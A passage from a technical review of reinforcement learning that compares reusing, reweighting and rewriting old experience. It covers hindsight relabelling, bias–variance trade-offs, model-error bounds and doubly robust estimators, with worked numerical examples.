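where n is the number of relevant actions and T is the total number. A demonstration with 4 relevant actions out of 20 gets a weight of 1.1, and one with 10 out of 20 gets 5.7. In unfamiliar rooms, this raised success from 93.3% to 97.8% with all the expert demonstrations. But it can only rebalance what the agent has achieved, so it can't supply examples of a task that the agent never completes.

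AgentHER is meant to produce new instructions as complex as the originals, but both examples in Ding's paper drop the condition that made the task difficult. One omits the 30-day limit on the software issues. The other replaces a search for a Michelin-starred restaurant open after 9 pm with a search for the best-rated one with a vegan menu. LfH limits this problem by continuing to train on the original task and relabelling only groups with many failures.

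### Luck described as intention

Hindsight bias can also affect written instructions. Suppose a shopping agent always buys from the first of four sellers without comparing prices, and this seller is the cheapest a quarter of the time. A model might label those purchases "buy from the cheapest seller". The prices are visible on the page, so a second model would confirm that the label is true. Every demonstration with this label is then a success, and the agent learns that picking the first seller reliably finds the lowest price.

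Neither Ding nor Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They checked whether the agent achieved the goal, but not whether it would do so again. Removing irrelevant actions does not help, because the lucky purchase is relevant to the goal.

LfH is less prone to this error because it scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction. If all eight attempts include the same clumsy shove and two of them knock the tape into the bowl, the average reward for "put the tape in the bowl" is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. These differences sum to zero, so the shove gets no net reinforcement. A method that imitated only the attempts that fit the label would imitate the shove along with the rest of the two successes.

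## Comparing the bias and variance of reusing, reweighting and rewriting

An agent with stale experience can reuse it unchanged, reweight it or rewrite it. For an average over N independent records, the mean squared error is

bias² + variance/N,

where the variance is that of a single record. More records shrink only the second term, so the best choice depends on how much data the agent has.

### One set of records, three estimates

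In the earlier importance sampling example, a sender used to send message B with probability 0.2 and now sends it with probability 0.8. Suppose an agent wants to estimate the new probability using only N old records.

If the agent reuses the records unchanged, its average estimate is 0.2. The bias is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it reweights them, each B counts as 4. The average estimate is then 0.8, so there is no bias, but the variance is 0.2 × 4² − 0.8² = 2.56.

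To rewrite the records, the agent replaces each message with one drawn from a model of the sender. If the model gives B a probability of 0.75, the bias is −0.05 and the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

| Method | Bias | Variance per record | Mean squared error, N = 100 | Mean squared error, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | −0.6 | 0.16 | 0.3616 | 0.3600 |
| Reweighting | 0 | 2.56 | 0.0256 | 0.0003 |
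| Rewriting | −0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.0044 | 0.0025 |

Rewriting has about a sixth of reweighting's error with 100 records, but about ten times its error with 10,000. The two are equal when

2.56/N = 0.0025 + 0.1875/N,

which gives N = 2.3725/0.0025 = 949. Reuse beats reweighting only with six records or fewer.

The crossover depends mainly on the square of the model's bias. It rises to about 3,800 records if the model predicts 0.775 and falls to 58 if the model predicts 0.6. If the program has the sender's actual policy, as in Ahilan and Dayan's experiments, rewriting has no bias in this example and performs best at every N.

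Longer sequences favour rewriting over reweighting. If the agent instead estimates how often the last of ten messages is B, and weights each record by the whole sequence, the variance rises to about 129,000. If the model's bias stayed at 0.05, the crossover would then be at about 52 million records.

Model errors can also accumulate over a sequence, but much more slowly. For returns between 0 and 1, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the error of a return predicted by simulation is at most

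ε_eval + min(1, H ε_sim),

where H is the number of simulated steps, ε_sim is the model's error per step, and ε_eval is the error in scoring the result. At 0.01 per step, ten steps can add 0.1 to the error, and 100 steps can add 1, which is the whole range. A model that predicts the return directly avoids the factor H, although it may be harder to train.

### Replaying the same records more often

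Replay can reduce the variance of rewritten data, but not the bias of the model behind them. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove this for a policy-gradient method that learns from biased rewards. If the method averages over K trajectories, the mean squared error of the gradient is

variance/K + ‖∇B‖²,

where B is the expected sum of the reward errors under the current policy. An equal error in every reward does no harm when episodes have a fixed length, because it leaves B the same whatever the agent does. The harmful errors are those that the agent can increase by changing its behaviour.

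Redrawing the same stored situations also reduces variance less than collecting new ones. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.95 in half of all situations and 0.55 in the other half, so the average is still 0.75. If the program redraws the message m times in each of N situations, the variance of the average is

0.04/N + 0.1475/(Nm).

The first term comes from which situations happen to be in the buffer, and the second from the random draws. With 100 situations and one draw per situation, the variance is 0.0019. Taking ten draws per situation reduces it to 0.00055, while using 1,000 different situations with one draw each would reduce it to 0.00019. The squared bias is 0.0025 in all three cases.

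A similar limit applies to gradients from replayed batches. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization*, reuse an old batch only if its weighted gradient estimate has at most c times the variance of a fresh one. They prove that the average over the reused batches then has at most cρ times the fresh variance, where ρ is the average correlation between the batches' estimates, including each batch's correlation of 1 with itself. With ten uncorrelated batches and c = 1.5, this bound is 0.15 times the fresh variance. It rises to 0.825 times if every pair of batches has a correlation of 0.5, so reusing ten batches may be little better than using one fresh batch.

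Zheng and colleagues also show that their bound on the bias grows with the age of the policies that produced the data. Reweighting removes only part of this bias, because the usual weights correct for the agent's choice of action but not for how often it would now visit each state. The single-message example avoids this problem because it has no earlier steps.

Random sampling adds some variance too, because it uses the buffer unevenly. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) simulated drawing four transitions at each step from a buffer of 20. Random sampling occasionally drew the same transition more than ten times and never drew some others. When the simulation instead shuffled the buffer and worked through it in order, it drew no transition more than six times.

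### How far wrong next states can shift the values

For rewritten next states, the size of the model's error gives a limit on the bias. Let e be the total variation distance between the model's distribution of next states and the true one, and suppose that all values lie between 0 and Vmax. At worst, the model moves a share e of the probability from states worth Vmax to states worth 0, or the other way round. This changes the average next value by at most e·Vmax. The target multiplies that value by γ, so

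bias of one target ≤ γ·e·Vmax.

This limit assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If the program also recomputes the reward from the wrong next state, the limit rises to e·Vmax for rewards between 0 and (1 − γ)·Vmax.

The targets also contain the agent's own value estimates, so errors feed back into later targets. Let D be the largest error in any Q value once learning has reached its fixed point, where further updates change nothing. Each Q value has the error of one rewritten target, plus γ times the error in the next state's value. That second error is at most D, because taking the maximum over actions can't enlarge it. Therefore

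D ≤ γ·e·Vmax + γD, and so D ≤ γ·e·Vmax/(1 − γ).

Suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so Vmax = 100. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability, e is 0.01. One target can then be wrong by at most 0.99, but the bound on the error at the fixed point is 99. Since every value lies between 0 and 100, this bound rules out almost nothing. With γ = 0.9 and the same model, Vmax is 10 and the bound is 0.9, which is much more useful.

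The bound is partly so loose because it overcounts. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this kind of argument lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step. After more than 100 steps, that adds up to more probability than there is. In fact, the predicted and true distributions still share at least (1 − e)ᵗ of their probability after t steps. For a fixed policy and correct rewards, this gives a limit of

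1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)),

which is 49.7 in the example.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this limit, so no proof can lower it without further assumptions. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model predicts a 1% chance per step of entering a state with no reward and no exit. The true value is 100, and the model's value is 50.3. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how a program trains its model rather than from better analysis of the error.

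### Why agents often do better than the bound

The worst case requires the model to make the same harmful mistake at every step, which is unusual. Timor and colleagues tested a related bound on 525 combinations of environment, policy and imperfect model. The bound always held, but the median overestimate was a factor of 29 in one group of control problems and 286 in a group of synthetic ones. In some cases the error came very close to the bound, so a model with a high bound can't be assumed safe.

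Total variation also does not depend on how far apart two states are. If a boat in calm water will end up at exactly 1 and the model predicts 1.05, e is 1, the highest possible value. But if values change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the target is wrong by at most 0.99 × 2 × 0.05, or about 0.1. The bound that Timor and colleagues tested uses distance in this way, but it applies only if small differences between states grow more slowly than discounting shrinks them.

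Simulating only a few steps limits the damage further. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) first derived a bound whose best rollout length was zero, meaning the agent should not use its model at all. They then measured how much the model's error increased as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, and found a smaller increase when the model had more training data. When they revised the bound to use the measured error, the best rollout length was above zero if that error was low enough.

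MBPO runs many short rollouts from stored states, while next-state rewriting simulates only a single step. MBPO learned faster than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods, but these tests used environments that stayed the same. After the environment changes, a model trained mostly on old data can be wrong at every step and in the same direction.

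Rewards may be safer to rewrite than next states. In a synthetic environment, Timor and colleagues found that the error of a learned reward model fell in proportion to N^(−0.96), where N is the number of training samples, while the error of the transition model fell in proportion to N^(−0.11). At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the reward error by 89% and the transition error by only 22%. One likely reason is that a reward is a single number, while a next state has many. The exact rates depend on the environment and the networks.

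### Four sources of bias

Rewriting can introduce bias through model error, an imperfect search for a label, selection on outcomes, or inconsistency between the fields it changes and those it keeps. More data helps with only some of these problems.

Model error affects any field that the program fills with a prediction. Recent data from the real environment can reduce this error, as can predicting fewer fields. In model-based HER, for example, Yang and colleagues simulate only the goal.

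Searching for a label can leave a mismatch even when the current controller is known exactly. In the earlier line example, a longer search would have removed only a tenth of HIRO's squared error. The search becomes harder when commands have many dimensions, because HIRO tries few candidates. Nachum and colleagues also deliberately bias the choice towards commands they consider plausible.

Selecting on outcomes causes hindsight bias, which Schramm and colleagues also describe as survivorship bias. This bias can remain even if the model is perfect and every relabelled record is true, and more data only makes the agent's estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value.

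Fields can be inconsistent with each other even if each is correct on its own. In the earlier example of a speaker that announces its moves, the rewritten messages and the recorded moves each have the right proportions, so checking each field separately would not reveal the problem.

Wu and Chen distinguish these kinds of bias from over-optimism, which arises when an agent takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. It can affect agents whether or not they rewrite anything. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.5. Importance weights can therefore lead to biased values even when each weighted estimate is unbiased, because the estimates' high variance makes their maximum too high on average.

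The table compares the forms of rewriting. "Low" variance means that the method does not multiply records by large weights.

| What the program rewrites | Main bias | Variance | Computing cost | What the program must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, from a state the agent reached | Selection on outcomes, if these are partly random | Low | One reward calculation | The reward function and which goal each state achieves |
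| Goal, from a simulation | Probably selection on outcomes | Low, plus variation between simulated paths | Several model and policy steps per transition | The same, plus a transition model and the current policy |
| Received message | Inconsistency, if the message is linked to a recorded action | That of the sender's current policy and the channel | One policy step for each link in the chain | Each sender's policy and observations, and the channel |
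| High-level command | Mismatch left by the search | Low, plus noise from random candidates | With HIRO, ten candidates checked over every step of the command | The current controller and the recorded states and actions |
| Next state | Model error | That of the model's predictions | One model step | A current transition model and the reward function |
| Learning target | Errors in the current value estimates or search model | Low for one step, higher for long sums of rewards | From one network evaluation to a full search | The current networks |
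| Task description | False labels and selection on outcomes | Low, plus variation in the generated text | One or more calls to a language model | How to judge whether the trajectory fits the description |

### Rewriting some fields and reweighting others

A program can rewrite one part of a transition and reweight another. Suppose a partner sends a radio message, which the program can safely rewrite, and independently makes a physical move, which it can't. If the weights for the message have a mean square of 3.25 and those for the move have a mean square of 1.5, the combined weights have a mean square of 3.25 × 1.5 = 4.875. A thousand old records are then worth about 205 fresh ones. If the program rewrites the message and weights only the move, they are worth about 667.

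USHER also combines rewriting with reweighting, but uses the weights to correct a bias that the rewriting causes. Without clipping, the weights for learning values could reach 100. To learn the probability of each label, Schramm and colleagues draw half of the substitute goals at random, which limits the weights to 2, and leave these weights unclipped.

Hindsight goals can make an unbiased method more stable. Schramm and colleagues tried learning the label probabilities with Blier and Ollivier's approach, which uses random goals for part of each update. The estimates for goals the agent had reached kept rising until a random goal was close enough to make them drop sharply, and then the cycle repeated. Using some hindsight goals in that part of the update prevented this, because the updates then also corrected the rising estimates.

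### Using old data to correct a model

Weights can also correct a model's predictions. In the message example, the agent can start from the prediction of 0.75 and use the old records only to estimate how wrong it is:

0.75 + w(Y − 0.75).

Here w is the importance weight, and Y is 1 for a B and 0 for an A. A record of B gives 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.75, and a record of A gives 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The average is

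0.2 × 1.75 + 0.8 × 0.5625 = 0.8,

so the model's bias is gone. The variance is 0.2256, compared with 2.56 for reweighting alone. With 100 records, the mean squared error is 0.0023, about half that of rewriting, and the corrected estimate is better whenever there are at least 16 records. A worse model still causes no bias, but it reduces the variance less. If the model predicted the old frequency of 0.2, the variance would be 1.69.

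Doubly robust estimators extend this idea by predicting a separate reward for each action:

average of [q̂(s, π_now) + w(r − q̂(s, a))].

Here q̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for the recorded action, and q̂(s, π_now) is the average prediction over the current policy's actions. This estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the weights are exactly right (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Correct predictions make the second term average to zero whatever the weights are, and correct weights cancel any error in the predictions. The simpler calculation with 0.75 relies on correct weights, because it does not make a separate prediction for each message. In practice, an agent usually has to estimate the predictions and sometimes the weights, so the guarantee is only approximate.

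Retrace similarly starts from the current Q estimate and adds weighted errors. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) uses the same idea to evaluate systems that rank items for users. If its reward model always predicts zero, the method reduces to importance weighting with the same adaptive weights.

For longer sequences, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, combine simulated rollouts with recorded ones to estimate how well a new policy would perform. Their doubly robust method, DR-PPI, works as follows:

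1. It splits the recorded trajectories into two halves and trains a model on one half.
2. It uses the model to simulate the new policy and averages the returns.
3. For each trajectory in the other half, it subtracts the average simulated return from the same starting state from the weighted real return.
4. It adds the average difference to the simulated estimate.
5. It swaps the two halves, repeats the process and averages the results.

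Splitting the data keeps the trajectories used to train a model separate from those used to correct it. Extra simulations reduce the variance of the second step, but the variance of the correction still depends on the number of real trajectories.

Mandyam and colleagues tested their methods on inventory management, robot control, a medical simulator and hospital records. Their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and were at least as narrow as those from real data alone. However, the correction can still use a product of weights over the whole trajectory. The researchers suggest capping the weights at √n for n trajectories, but their proof does not cover the bias this adds.

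An agent can also accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. MAGIC, which Thomas and Brunskill introduced in 2016, blends a model's estimate with doubly robust estimates that use different numbers of recorded steps. It chooses the blend with the lowest estimated mean squared error. In the message example with 949 records, reweighting and rewriting each have an error of 0.0027, and an equal blend of the two has an error of 0.0013. The corrected estimate above has an even lower error, 0.0002, because the weights in that example are exact.

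Exact weights are rarely available after the physics changes, but a few fresh records could correct the model without weights if they come from the current environment and policy. Mandyam and colleagues build on prediction-powered inference, a statistical method of this kind that averages a model's predictions over a large dataset and adds the model's average error on a smaller set of real outcomes.

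Suppose the true probabilities of B in the two kinds of situation above are 1 and 0.6, so the model's predictions of 0.95 and 0.55 are both 0.05 too low. The average of 100 fresh records has a mean squared error of 0.0016. Using those records to correct the model's predictions for 10,000 old situations reduces the error to 0.0012, if the old situations are still typical. Rewriting alone has a mean squared error of at least 0.0025, however many old records the program uses.
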